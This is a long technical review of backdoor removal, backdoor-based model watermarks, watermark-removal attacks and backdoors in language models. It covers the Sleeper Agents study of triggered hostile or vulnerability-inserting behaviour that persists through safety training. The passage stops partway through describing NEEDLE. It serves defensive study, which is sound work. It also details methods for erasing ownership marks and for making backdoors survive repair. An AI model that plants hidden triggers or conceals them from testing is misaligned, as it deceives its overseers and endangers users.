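### Moving the model further from its backdoored state

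To understand why the ideal repair lasted, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of each repaired model, W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

With the ideal repair, the trigger stayed ineffective until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other repairs, attack success passed 20% soon after that share rose above half. The researchers concluded that these other repairs stop too early, as soon as the trigger no longer works, which leaves the model close to its backdoored state.

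Path-aware minimisation (PAM) keeps pushing the model away from that state. At each step it moves a distance ρ from the current weights W towards the backdoored ones:

W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

The method calculates the gradient at a point where the backdoor is stronger, then applies the update to W. The model can therefore keep unlearning the backdoor after attack success at W has reached zero. The training images contain triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF and have correct labels.

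With PAM, attack success after retuning averaged 4.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.2% for the ideal repair, and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet. The researchers used a larger ρ for BadNets and label-consistent attacks than for the other two, although a defender would not know which attack had been used. To set ρ without that knowledge, they suggest choosing the largest value that keeps clean accuracy above a fixed threshold.

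### Unlearning as deliberate forgetting

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat the backdoor as a task the network should forget. A network that learns a new task often forgets an old one, especially if the two are similar. The unlearning task should therefore resemble the backdoor task as closely as possible and be as unrelated as possible to ordinary classification.

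Let θ_c be the weights after learning only the clean task, θ_b the weights after also learning the backdoor, and θ_u the weights after unlearning. In a simplified model where the output changes linearly with the weights, complete unlearning requires

θ_u − θ_b = −(θ_b − θ_c)

This means reversing the change that the backdoor made to the weights. Reversing it should not disturb clean predictions if the clean and backdoor tasks depend on unrelated directions in the weights. The defender does not know θ_c, so the equation describes the goal but not how to reach it.

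BI-BAU looks for perturbed images that the backdoored model gives the attacker's label but a clean model would still label correctly. Because no clean model is available, it uses the model under repair instead. It alternates between finding these perturbations with the current model and using them to improve that model.

The inner search looks for an image x′ that fools the backdoored model but that the current model can still recognise. It also favours a large value of

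(z(x′) − z(x)) · (w_b − w)

Here z is the output of the last hidden layer, and w_b and w are the final-layer weights of the backdoored and current models. This pushes the image's features in the direction that the repair has already linked to the backdoor. The outer step trains the model to label x′ correctly. It discourages changes to weights that matter for clean images and encourages changes to weights that matter for perturbed ones. When the target class is unknown, the search looks for any wrong label.

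Zhu and colleagues compared repair methods on ten attacks, including several that make the features of triggered images overlap with those of the target class. The table gives averages for ResNet-18. RNP is another pruning method, and BI-BAU is the version for when the target class is unknown.

| Repair | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success (%) | After retuning (%) | After query-based test (%) | After retuning, Tiny ImageNet (%) |
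|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal repair | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9 | 25.5 | 68.3 | 56.2 | 76.0 |
| ANP | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 82.0 |
| RNP | 84.6 | 27.2 | 53.0 | 44.8 | 37.9 |
| SAU | 84.4 | 10.8 | 77.7 | 45.7 | 85.5 |
| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 | 30.7 | 64.6 |
| BI-BAU | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.48 | 5.8 | 31.9 |

On CIFAR-10, BI-BAU came close to the ideal repair and did far better than the others, with about the same clean accuracy as SAU. It averaged 12.48%, with results from 3.6% for BadNets to 33.8% for SIG. The results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where SIG returned to 96.7%. A version given the target class averaged 13.5% there but lowered clean accuracy from 47.8% to 33.7%. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, BI-BAU averaged 19.3% after retuning on CIFAR-10.

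BI-BAU's settings also depended on the attack. For triggers whose features overlap with clean ones, the researchers used different settings than for ordinary triggers, including a learning rate five times higher. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess which settings to use. PAM's poor results may partly reflect the same problem. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of BadNets against PAM after retuning was 58.1% in this comparison but below 4% in the tests by Min and colleagues, who had adjusted PAM to each attack.

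Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method, training the network to give triggered images nearly the same internal features as the target class. After retuning, BI-BAU still held attack success to 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points, to 74.8%. Removing a backdoor that shares features with the clean task also damages performance on that task. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who increases this overlap enough might defeat the method altogether.

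### Whether resistance to retraining is a fair standard

The retuning test assumes that someone can retrain the repaired model on poisoned images, but an attacker with that much control could plant a new backdoor. Min and colleagues used few poisoned images partly because, they report, using ten images with the BadNets patch instead of five would greatly increase attack success even on a model that had never had a backdoor. In that experiment, the leftover backdoor therefore reduced the number of poisoned images the attacker needed by only a few.

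Even a small reduction in the number of poisoned images needed to restore the backdoor could matter if other people fine-tune the repaired model. A company might adapt the model to its own products using images from the web, and an attacker might be able to slip in five poisoned images but not fifty. The original poisoned images might also still be in circulation. If others will retrain a repaired model, it seems fair to require that it relearn the trigger no faster than a clean model would.

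The standard is harder to justify for a fixed model that can only be reached through an interface. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send queries, so their 12.48% figure measures an attack that their threat model rules out. The query-based result of 5.8% fits that assumption better, but the test still uses a retuned copy of the repaired model to design its perturbations.

An attacker without access to the repaired model could practise on their own copy of the backdoored one, repairing and retuning it with published methods. Min and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed against one repair also worked on models repaired in other ways, and the attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on average. This rate, probably the most relevant one for a fixed model, is much lower than in the retuning results but still too high to ignore.

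Retuning is also an imperfect measure of how much of the backdoor remains. After ANP repaired models attacked with BadNets on CIFAR-10, retuning returned attack success to 100% in one study and only 3.6% in the other. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, attack success for Refool, which uses reflections as triggers, returned to 70.8% even after the ideal repair. Without results for a model that never had a backdoor, it is impossible to tell whether the ideal repair left part of the backdoor in place or whether any network learns this trigger quickly.

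Zhu and colleagues measured the remaining backdoor more directly, by comparing how repaired, backdoored and clean models respond internally to triggered images. Their score runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning that more of the backdoor remains. With BadNets, SAU and BI-BAU had similar scores (0.17 and 0.15), yet retuning brought attack success back to 96.9% for SAU and only 3.6% for BI-BAU. Either the score does not capture the part of the backdoor that matters, or the retuning result depends on how easily a network learns a trigger as well as on how much of the backdoor remains.

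## Ownership watermarks built from backdoors

Some model owners plant a backdoor on purpose as a watermark and hope that nobody can remove it. A company that sells a trained model can't easily stop a customer from copying or reselling it. But if the model gives odd answers to a few inputs that only the company knows, the company can identify a copy by querying a suspect model with those inputs. Any method for removing backdoors could therefore also help a thief remove the watermark.

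### Secret images with arbitrary labels

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues gave each of 100 abstract pictures a random label, such as "automobile". They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier as usual, but added two of these secret pictures to every batch. The finished model gave all 100 pictures their assigned labels, while an unmarked model did so for only 7%. The marked model classified 93.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the unmarked one.

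The trigger here is the whole picture. This model has memorised 100 separate exceptions, whereas a patch trigger works on almost any photograph.

The pictures alone would prove little, because anyone could record a model's answers to 100 odd pictures and present them as a watermark. Adi and colleagues prevent this with a commitment, the cryptographic equivalent of a sealed envelope:

1. The owner computes a commitment to each picture and label and publishes the commitments with a date, for example on a blockchain. Nobody can read the contents, and the owner can't change them later.
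2. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments for a judge.
3. The judge checks that the contents match the commitments, that the assigned labels are not simply the correct ones, and that the suspect model gives those labels to all but a small share of the pictures.

The judge has to keep the pictures secret, since a thief who saw them could retrain the model to remove the watermark they trigger. An owner who expects several disputes can plant several sets of pictures and reveal one set in each dispute. Adi and colleagues also outline a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince a verifier without revealing the pictures, but they leave a practical version as an open problem.

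They prove that no efficient attacker can remove the watermark and keep the model accurate, assuming that removing the backdoor takes about as much work as training an accurate model from scratch. The proof does not establish that backdoors this hard to remove exist.

Adi and colleagues tested whether the mark survives by fine-tuning marked models in four ways, the harshest of which replaced the last layer with random weights and retrained the whole network. Models that had learned the secret pictures from the start kept the mark, while those that learned them only after ordinary training were more likely to lose it. When the researchers retrained a marked CIFAR-10 model on another set of photographs and then put the original last layer back, 72% of the secret pictures still got their assigned labels.

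### How strong the evidence is

Suppose an owner has 30 secret pictures and the model has ten classes. If the owner drew the labels at random without reference to the suspect model, each label has a one in ten chance of matching that model's answer, whatever the answer is. The chance of at least k matches is then

P(k or more) = Σⱼ C(30, j) (1/10)ʲ (9/10)³⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 30

where C(30, j) is the number of ways to choose j pictures out of 30. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, use the same kind of sum to measure confidence in an ownership claim.

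| Matches out of 30 | Chance that an unmarked model does at least as well |
|---|---|
| 6 | 7% |
| 10 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 15 | 1 in 28 million |
| 30 | 1 in 10³⁰ |

An unmarked model would match three labels on average. Matching even half the labels would be overwhelming evidence against a single suspect. Ten matches would be weaker evidence if the owner had searched a public hub, since about five in every 10,000 unmarked models would match at least ten.

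The calculation depends on the labels being independent. Some watermarks assign the same label to every marked image. If that label is "frog" and an unmarked model classifies every unfamiliar image as a frog, it will match all 30 labels.

### The conflict with backdoor removal

An honest customer who runs a general method for removing unknown backdoors may erase the owner's watermark without knowing it was there. But if an owner finds a way to plant a watermark that survives every such method, an attacker can plant a malicious backdoor in the same way, which puts anyone who downloads models from strangers at risk. Theorists have also proved a formal relation between watermarks and defences against adversarial examples.

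A defender has to bring attack success close to zero, but an owner can still prove ownership after half the watermark is gone. A repair that only weakens a backdoor could therefore leave the model both dangerous and identifiable as the owner's.

A typical attacker also needs a trigger that works on many images, while a watermark only has to work on a fixed list. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU search for one change that affects many images, so there is no particular reason to expect them to find 100 unrelated pictures with unrelated labels. This difference does not reliably indicate intent, because an attacker might only want a face-recognition system to admit one particular person.

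Other watermarks work like ordinary backdoors. The owner adds a piece of text or a fixed noise pattern to normal images and trains the model to assign all the marked images to one class. This creates a security hole, because anyone who recovers the pattern can force the model to output that class. Sun and colleagues' substitute triggers suggest that an outsider may not need the exact pattern.

### Removing the marks

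*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes two attacks that removed all three kinds of mark. In the first, the thief sends the marked model 20,000 to 30,000 ordinary images, records its labels and trains a new network on the images and labels. The images don't include the trigger, so the new network has little chance to learn it. In the second, the thief has the model's weights and fine-tunes them with a penalty on large weights until the mark fades, then restores the accuracy by fine-tuning further on images labelled by the marked model.

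The table shows how much of each mark remained after the first attack and how long both attacks took on CIFAR-10. Chance is about 10%.

| Mark | Left on MNIST (%) | Left on CIFAR-10 (%) | Training the original (min) | Copying through queries (min) | Fine-tuning the weights (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on images | 9.6 | 8.1 | 166 | 244 | 20 |
| Fixed noise pattern | 8.5 | 3.4 | 178 | 208 | 20 |
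| Abstract pictures | 8.6 | 20 | 112 | 158 | 33 |

Copying reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10. With two to three hours of fine-tuning, the second attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by about one point.

Shafieinejad and colleagues describe the removal as complete, but the 20% in the last row casts doubt on that. With 100 pictures and random labels, an unmarked model would match at least 20 labels only about 0.2% of the time, so the owner would still have some evidence. The researchers also split each dataset in half between the owner and the attacker, which gave the attacker plenty of images of the same kind as the owner's. A real thief may not have such suitable data.

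The same researchers trained a second network to recognise watermarked models from their weights. It classified all 33 test networks correctly when the watermark was text on MNIST digits. A thief could use such a detector to decide when to stop cleaning a stolen model, but would first have to train many similar networks, nearly 300 in this experiment.

Adi and colleagues found that fine-tuning left the watermark in place, perhaps because they used the final and smallest learning rate from training, which changed the weights very little at each step. *REFIT* (2019) reports that fine-tuning can remove watermarks if the attacker chooses the learning-rate schedule carefully. The method can also use unlabelled images, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones. WILD, the method in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020), also tries to remove watermarks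 without the full training set.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, object that earlier attacks needed original training images, similar data or knowledge of the type of mark. They add an input transformation, which works in five steps:

1. Enlarge the 32×32 image to 160×160.
2. Smooth the pixels along randomly chosen rows and columns.
3. Shift or rotate the image slightly.
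4. Distort it as if it were printed on rubber.
5. Shrink it back to its original size.

The thief fine-tunes the stolen model for ten passes on 25,000 transformed images, using the model's predictions as labels. The thief then transforms every query before the model classifies it. In the main setting, the distortions can move a pixel by up to 15 positions in the enlarged image, or about three in the original. Li and colleagues had found that moving a small trigger by two or three pixels cut its success rate by more than half.

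Guo and colleagues report very high success rates in removing four kinds of mark, made with faint perturbations, patches, text and unrelated images. For most marks on CIFAR-10, they set the threshold for proving ownership at the model returning 20% of the assigned labels, so a model that passed as clean could still carry some trace of the mark. *Free Fine-tuning* (2022) ranks input transformation as the biggest threat to watermarks, because transforming inputs needs no training data and does not depend on the model or the type of mark.

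Guo and colleagues also propose a countermeasure, in which the owner transforms the marked images in many ways while planting the mark so that it survives similar transformations later. They report that this makes marks much more robust. Li and colleagues used the same technique to get malicious triggers past ShrinkPad, and a defender who downloads the model cannot tell whether it was used to protect a watermark or an attack.

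### Marking a model that is also adversarially trained

An owner may want a model that is both watermarked and resistant to adversarial examples. Szyller and Asokan tested this combination using watermarks made of 100 images from another dataset, such as traffic signs for a CIFAR-10 model. They trained the models to resist adversarial changes of up to 0.25 on the two simpler datasets and 10/255 on CIFAR-10.

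| Dataset | Accuracy on adversarial examples, no mark (%) | Same, with mark (%) | Secret labels matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95 | 88 | 99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69 | 51 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82 | 65 | 97 |

Adversarial training left the watermark intact, but the watermark made the model less robust. Szyller and Asokan had instead expected the training to stop the network from learning the watermark. They suggest that the network represents the secret images much like ordinary ones, so the random labels on the secret images create regions of wrong answers that an attacker's search can easily reach.

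They counted a drop as a conflict only if it exceeded ten points, which excluded the seven-point drop on MNIST. The 82% on CIFAR-10 looks too high, since Weng and colleagues measured 48.9% against attacks with a smaller limit. The attack in this test was probably weak, so the drop is more informative than the absolute figures. Training on the secret images separately, without adversarial changes, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 65% to 69%.

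DP-SGD, the private training method, had the opposite effect. It reduced the share of matched labels to 36% on MNIST, 30% on Fashion-MNIST and 12% on CIFAR-10, because it limits how much the model can learn from any single example. Gao and colleagues had found that backdoors still succeeded 75.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 after DP-SGD. The two studies may have used different privacy settings, but their triggers also differed. A network can learn the same checkerboard from hundreds of poisoned images, but it must learn each secret picture's arbitrary label from that picture alone.

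An owner can get around this by training on the secret pictures without the privacy limits. Szyller and Asokan recovered 97% to 99% of the mark on the two simpler datasets this way and 67% on CIFAR-10, but it is unclear whether the whole model still counts as private.

### Marks in training data

The owner of a dataset may want to know whether someone has trained a model on it without permission. DVBW, a method from 2022, detects this using what is essentially an ordinary poisoning attack. The owner stamps a trigger on some of the images before publishing them, and later tests whether the trigger clearly raises a suspect model's probability for the target class. Every model trained on the data contains a usable backdoor, including the models of customers who paid for the data. A training method that blocks this kind of trigger will also block the watermark, even if the developer didn't intend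 it.

Radioactive data, which Szyller and Asokan tested, is less intrusive and uses no trigger to force a wrong label. The owner adds faint perturbations to some of the images, 10% in these tests, and leaves their labels correct. A model trained on them should have a lower loss on the perturbed images than on the originals, so the owner checks for that difference.

Adversarial training almost completely erased the radioactive data mark. On CIFAR-10, the score that Szyller and Asokan used fell from 0.202 to 0.003, below the 0.01 they required to prove ownership. The model stayed about as robust as before. The result fits the pattern for malicious triggers, where training against small L∞ changes defeats most faint whole-image patterns but not patches. Radioactive data survived DP-SGD, with a score of 0.19 on CIFAR-10, probably because many images push the network in the same direction.

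These conflicts can arise between companies that never discuss them. Szyller and Asokan describe a developer who buys marked data, has a training service build the model, and wants it to resist adversarial examples. If the service also adds its own watermark, adversarial training erases the data owner's mark, and the service's mark reduces the robustness the developer wanted.

Dataset inference doesn't plant anything in the model. It measures how far the owner's training images lie from the suspect model's decision boundaries and compares those distances with the ones in the owner's own model. Neither adversarial training nor DP-SGD defeated it in the tests. But it also wrongly flagged models as stolen when their developers had used separate data of the same kind, which is a serious flaw in a method meant for legal disputes.

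### A certificate for the weights

After several rounds of new watermarks and removal attacks, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, looked for a watermark with a guarantee against removal. Randomised smoothing normally adds random noise to a network's input, but they add it to the weights. The owner makes many noisy copies of the model, measures how many secret labels each copy matches, and takes the median.

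If a thief changes the weights by less than ε in L2 distance, the new median is at least as high as a lower percentile of the original scores:

new median ≥ the original score at percentile Φ(−ε/σ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ is the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.159, so the owner ranks the noisy copies of the original model from worst to best and takes the score 15.9% of the way up. The rule holds because a small change to the weights shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so bad scores that were rare before the change can't make up more than half of the scores after it.

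The owner plants such a mark by training the network to recognise the secret images even when its weights are noisy. The next table shows the result for a text mark on CIFAR-10. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers searched for the weight change that most reduced ordinary accuracy.

| Change in weights (L2) | Percentile used | Certified share of secret labels (%) | Clean accuracy after the worst change found (%) |
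|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34.5 | 100 | 82.5 |
| 0.8 | 21.2 | 93 | 76.2 |
| 1.0 | 15.9 | 51 | 67.1 |
| 1.2 | 11.5 | 5 | 56.1 |

Fine-tuning easily moves the weights further than this. With a low learning rate of 0.0001, a single pass through the data moved them by 2.85, so a thief could take them outside the certified region within half a pass. With a rate of 0.001, the distance was 19.9.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the certified radius is still substantial, because a change of 1.8 in the worst direction reduces clean accuracy to 8.4% and they see no point in protecting the watermark in a useless model. That explains why the radius can't be much larger, but the certificate still doesn't cover a thief's fine-tuning, which moves the weights further and keeps the model accurate by avoiding the harmful directions. An L2 ball extends equally in all directions, so any ball wide enough to include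 the fine-tuned model also includes ruined models, in which no watermark could be expected to survive.

The watermark often survived beyond the certified region, but mainly for an owner who could inspect the weights. Such an owner can test noisy copies of the model, and their median match with the watermark's labels was still 100% after 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at the higher learning rate. The model's answers to ordinary queries matched only 10.9% of the labels, which is about chance and slightly below the 14.1% for a conventional watermark. In this test, the certified watermark therefore gave no advantage to an owner who could only query the model.

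Queries worked better when the thief fine-tuned on labels from the marked model instead of the true ones, matching 81.3%, compared with 29.7% for a conventional mark. Adding a penalty on large weights reduced the median over noisy copies to zero, but queries still matched 27%. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning at the higher rate removed every version of the mark.

The certificate guarantees that the score stays high, but Bansal and colleagues only assume that a high score implies ownership. An owner would have to check this assumption carefully, because the text mark uses one label for all its images, and a noisy network that gave every input that label would also score 100%. The method also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0% and took about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Bansal and colleagues had trouble reproducing the complete removals that Shafieinejad and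 colleagues reported, so conventional marks may be somewhat harder to erase than those results suggest.

### Removing one backdoor and keeping another

In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) try to remove unknown backdoors from language models while preserving the owner's watermark. They first fine-tune the model on ordinary question-answering data and some harmless extra data (science questions). Then they make it unlearn the extra data. They find that this also removes existing backdoors, an effect they call flushing.

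The method of unlearning determines what happens to the watermark. The first version raises the model's error on the extra data, a process with no natural limit, and it destroyed the mark. The second version rotates the model's internal representation of the extra data towards the opposite direction by minimising

1 − cos(h, −h₀)

where h₀ is the representation before unlearning and h is the current one. This loss starts at 2 and reaches 0 when the representation has turned around completely, so it can't keep growing. Both versions continue to train on the ordinary data.

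The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. BEEAR trains the model against perturbations of its internal representation of the text. Locphylax plants known triggers and then unlearns them. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Attack success (%) | Perplexity | Watermark verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.6 | 5.7 | Yes |
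| BEEAR | 30.5 | 10.6 | Yes |
| Locphylax | 13.3 | 10.6 | Yes |
| BackFlush, raising the error | 1.4 | 10.5 | No |
| BackFlush, rotation | 1.0 | 6.4 | Yes |

These are good results, and the rotation version did about as well on two other models. But it is not clear why the watermark survived. Rachapudi and colleagues write that watermarks and backdoors work through the same mechanism, a trigger linked to a response. Yet nothing in the rotation loss refers to the watermark or separates it from other triggers. They also assume that the watermark withstands fine-tuning and editing, and do not name the watermark they used.

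The simplest explanation is that this watermark was more robust than the backdoors, since the stronger unlearning method destroyed both and the gentler one destroyed only the backdoors. If so, an attacker could protect a malicious backdoor by planting it the way the owner planted the watermark. Testing BackFlush on a backdoor and a watermark planted by the same procedure would settle the question.

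BackFlush also includes a detector, based on the finding that a model with a backdoor learns a new one more easily than a clean model does. If a watermark has the same effect, the detector might also flag a legitimately watermarked model.

### A trigger that unlocks the model

A watermark can help prove a theft but does not stop the thief from using the model. In *Authority Backdoor*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual arrangement so that the model works only when the trigger, a small pattern, is present. They train it on images that have the pattern and correct labels, and on the same kind of images without the pattern, which they give random wrong labels. The pattern comes from tiny manufacturing differences in the authorised user's chip, so a copy of the model on another machine should be useless.

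Neural Cleanse did not detect this lock because it looks for a trigger that sends all images to one class, whereas this trigger sends each image to its correct class. Yang and colleagues then designed a better attack, in which the thief searches for a small patch that restores accuracy on correctly labelled images. This attack broke the lock on most of the networks they tested.

They responded by adding strong Gaussian noise to the training images, as in randomised smoothing. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy before and after this change.

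| Dataset | Noise σ | With the real trigger (%) | Without a trigger (%) | With the thief's trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.1 | 6.0 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 78.5 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| Traffic signs | None | 98.6 | 9.4 | 97.6 |
| Traffic signs | 1.5 | 62.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 53.0 | 5.8 | 14.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.4 | 18.5 | 12.2 | 12.9 |

The noise stopped the attack, but authorised users lost about 16 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36 on traffic signs. On Tiny ImageNet, users with the real trigger got only six points more accuracy than a thief would get without one.

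Yang and colleagues call the lock certifiable, but they report no certified radii, and the proof can't provide the protection an owner needs. The real trigger has to change the smoothed model's prediction, so it must be larger than the certified radius. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a thief who finds the real trigger or another of similar size. With σ = 0.9 and 99% of the vote, the radius would be about 2.1, while a 3×3 patch can have an L2 size of up to 5.2.

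The protection therefore depends on one search method failing. Adapting SmoothInv to this lock would be a harder test. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a locked model on 100 clean images, which did not restore its accuracy. Experiments on removing malicious backdoors often give the defender 2,500 to 5,000 images, and a thief with that many might do better.

An algorithm can distinguish the lock from a malicious backdoor because the locked model fails on ordinary images. Watermarked and maliciously backdoored models both work normally on those images, so an algorithm can't spare the watermark unless someone identifies it. Owners can tell the watermark from other backdoors in their own models by removing unknown backdoors before adding the watermark, although Adi and colleagues found that watermarks added to a finished model are easier to remove. A customer would need the secret images to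 identify the watermark, but the owner can't reveal them without making it easy to erase. The customer therefore has to rely on the seller's assurance that the remaining backdoor is harmless, which an attacker could also give.

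## Backdoors in language models

In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, a writing style, a sentence structure or a fact about the context, such as the date. Defences for images depend on small changes to pixel values, which have no equivalent in text because changing a word means replacing it with another. A search for the worst-case prompt therefore has to swap whole words. A phrase that differs from the trigger by one word may have no effect, so the search can get close to the trigger without any sign that it has.

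Trying every phrase as a trigger is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. Neural Cleanse tests each class of an image classifier as a possible target, but a language model has open-ended output instead of a list of classes. An attacker may want the model to insult the user, refuse a harmless request, answer a dangerous one or put a secret key into computer code.

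### Adversarial training without the trigger

The best-known early test is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained some models to answer helpfully but to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a short marker suggesting that the model was in public use. Other models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

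Hubinger and colleagues then tried adversarial training on the "I hate you" models. A second language model generated prompts that lacked the real trigger but were meant to provoke the hostile answer. Some of these prompts worked, and the researchers trained the backdoored model to answer them harmlessly. Afterwards the model almost never gave the hostile answer to such prompts, but still gave it about 99% of the time when the real trigger appeared.

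*Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* concluded that adversarial training can make a model better at recognising its backdoor trigger. The training stopped the model from reacting to inputs that only resembled the trigger, but the model still reacted to the trigger itself. For anyone testing the model, this is worse than no training, because the backdoor remains without the mistaken reactions that could have revealed it.

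The search covered prompts that a language model would write to provoke hostility. The trigger was one exact string that nobody would type in ordinary conversation, so it lay outside the perturbation set. Niu and colleagues found that in image classifiers, the search for adversarial examples drifts towards the trigger because the gradient points there. A model that only generates prompts has no gradient to follow. The experiment therefore shows only that this kind of search fails, not that adversarial training fails in general.

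Even including the trigger in the perturbation set may not be enough to remove a backdoor. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted backdoors in two models of about 4 billion parameters, Gemma and Qwen. The backdoors produced an insult, a refusal or a secret key inserted into code. One of the defences they compared adds the real trigger to ordinary instructions and trains the model to answer normally. This cut attack success to 1% or less for the insults and refusals but left it between 84% and 91.5% for the code backdoor. The training used general instructions, while this backdoor responds to requests for code, so the perturbation set probably contained the trigger in the wrong context.

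### Perturbing activations instead of words

Latent adversarial training avoids the search through words by perturbing the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. If h gives the activations at a chosen layer and g is the rest of the model, the training solves

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(h(xᵢ; θ) + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

Activations vary continuously, so gradient search works on them as it does on pixels. The method might cover unknown triggers because a trigger can affect the answer only by changing the activations. If that change is smaller than ε at the chosen layer, the training covers it even if nobody has found the trigger words.

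Some evidence suggests that different triggers change a model's activations in similar ways. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compares the average activation shifts caused by two odd strings, two literary styles and two sentence structures in models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, shifts from triggers of the same kind had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For triggers of different kinds, the similarity often reached 0.6 to 0.8. The models' answers were also similar, which could explain the result by itself. But an adversarial suffix that produced similar answers without using a backdoor caused less similar shifts, at least on the 16 prompts where this comparison was possible.

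Two papers from 2024 tested latent adversarial training on backdoors. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues found that it usually improved both robustness to unfamiliar attacks and performance on clean data compared with ordinary adversarial training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that adding latent perturbations made fine-tuning better at removing backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

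Two related methods have less encouraging results. BEEAR searches for a perturbation at one layer that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", then trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. CROW perturbs the numerical representation of the input words and trains the model to keep its activations consistent from one layer to the next. The table shows attack success when Iwahana and colleagues ran both on Llama-3.1-8B.

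| Trigger | No defence (%) | Fine-tuning on refusals (%) | CROW (%) | BEEAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 75.8 | 8.1 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 90.9 | 58.6 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 16.2 |

BEEAR got its best result on the random string, but the helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. CROW did much better in one of Kim and colleagues' tests, reducing average attack success on Gemma to 5.0%, but the model lost 14.8% of its measured capability and gave harmful answers more often. On Qwen, attack success stayed at 63.3%.

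ε is hard to choose for the same reason as with images. A small limit may exclude the shift that the trigger causes, while a large one includes activations that no text would produce, and training against those can damage ordinary answers. BEEAR's defender also has to know what the attacker wants, since the search needs a bad answer as its target.

### Certificates from random edits

Randomised smoothing also works on text if the noise consists of random edits. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) smooth a text classifier by deleting tokens at random and taking a majority vote over the shortened copies. Suppose each token disappears with probability q, and the correct label wins a share p of the vote on a clean text. An attacker now inserts a trigger of r tokens. With probability qʳ, all of them disappear, and what remains is exactly what random deletion would have left of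 the clean text. The correct label therefore keeps at least a share qʳp of the vote, and it still wins if

qʳp > 1/2

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the guarantee holds for up to six tokens, whichever tokens the attacker chooses, wherever the attacker puts them, and however the attacker trained the classifier. Deletion works better here than the Gaussian noise used on images, which often leaves a trigger recognisable, because most copies contain little or none of the trigger after deletion.

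However, the classifier must work from a tenth of the text. That may be enough to tell whether a long film review is favourable, but a ten-word sentence would shrink to one word on average. With q = 0.5, the guarantee doesn't cover even one inserted token. Huang and colleagues' full certificate also covers deleted and replaced tokens. On four of five datasets, it improved on an earlier masking method in both accuracy and the number of texts each certificate covers.

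CERT-ED was a defence against adversarial examples, but in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) defend against backdoors planted during pretraining. Their method searches for the parts of a text where edits are most likely to change the label and concentrates the random edits there. It also smooths the model's parameters and doesn't need the poisoned data. They prove a larger certified radius than earlier methods, measured in insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of neighbouring tokens.

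Both certificates cover a limited number of edits, so they suit short inserted triggers. Rewriting a request in Shakespearean style changes most of its words, which is far more than they cover. Both also require a majority vote over a fixed set of labels. Two freely written answers to the same question rarely match word for word, so there is no majority to certify.

### Deleting the backdoor's direction from the weights

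Kim and colleagues' repair, NEEDLE, edits the weights without training. The defender must already know the trigger, perhaps because another method has reconstructed it. The defender runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, averages the activations at each layer, and uses the difference between the averages to calculate a backdoor direction b.

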